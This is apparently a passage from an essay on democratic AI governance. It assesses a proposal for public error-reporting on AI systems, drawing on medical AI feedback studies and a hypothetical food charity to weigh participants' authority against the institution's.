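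Dai and colleagues draw on two American precedents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond, but they know of no further enforcement or legislation resulting from its complaint database. The national system for reporting side effects of vaccines is used to find problems that are reported unusually often, and later analysis of its reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. At the food charity, one complaint from a reopened pantry might look like bad luck, but ten would show that the models misread gaps in donations.

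Dai and colleagues also argue that a government is legitimate only if the governed continue to consent for as long as it holds power, and can object to what it is doing and revoke their consent. Designers of "democratic" AI usually collect the public's views during development, as if consent were a single event. Their argument is a good reason to reject the idea that 50 answers in one session could license a model indefinitely. But it supports a power to revoke consent, which the proposal doesn't provide. Filing a report revokes nothing, because the administrator decides what to do about it, and Dai and colleagues concede that a developer need not fix the problems that reports uncover.

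Nobody seems to have tried the full scheme on an AI system in public. The June 2026 version of the proposal says that, to its authors' knowledge, public mechanisms of this kind are not in mainstream use. The nearest thing to a trial is *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined comments that doctors in a large American hospital system sent from within software that writes up their appointments. The comments revealed real problems, including wrong drug names and doses, but there were only 467 of them for 50,123 appointments. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none, while one sent 151. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come largely from a single specialist. A lack of comments didn't show that the software was working well, since doctors may correct an error without reporting it. The researchers grouped the comments only afterwards,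 so the study tested whether reports contain useful information, not whether they lead to action.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a smaller example that did connect reports with responses. Over about three months, the project team received more than 107 comments on a medical AI tool. It linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome, which could be a fix, a request for more detail or an explanation that the tool was working as intended. In both examples, the reports came from clinicians who used the software, not from patients. At the charity, that would be like hearing from the dispatchers but not from the people who eat the food.

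### Participants' authority and the institution's

Suppose the charity asks both five participants and its director about a difficult donation, and the director disagrees with the participants. Whose answer takes effect determines whether the system operates on the participants' authority or the charity's.

If a decision on a new case is the participants' answer, the models vote with the participants' permission. A vote from an expired or withdrawn model is then invalid, like a ballot cast on behalf of someone who has left the electorate. This permission gives the decision authority only if the participants had a right to decide the matter.

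If the director's answer takes effect, the models and the panel are giving her evidence. She can depart from it if she gives her reasons and answers to the board. When a participant withdraws, she loses some evidence, but her decisions remain valid. An expired model may still be worth consulting, as an old survey is. This arrangement can also cover organisations that took no part, as long as the charity had the right to decide. But the charity can no longer claim that its stakeholders made the decision, and the participants have to accept that they are advisers.

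A board could also combine the two by delegating a limited power to the participants, such as allocating ordinary food donations in Pittsburgh for one year. Their votes would count because the board had authorized them, and their models' votes would count only while both the board's delegation and the participants' permission lasted. The manager who loses a donation could appeal to the board, which couldn't answer her by saying that the models had decided.
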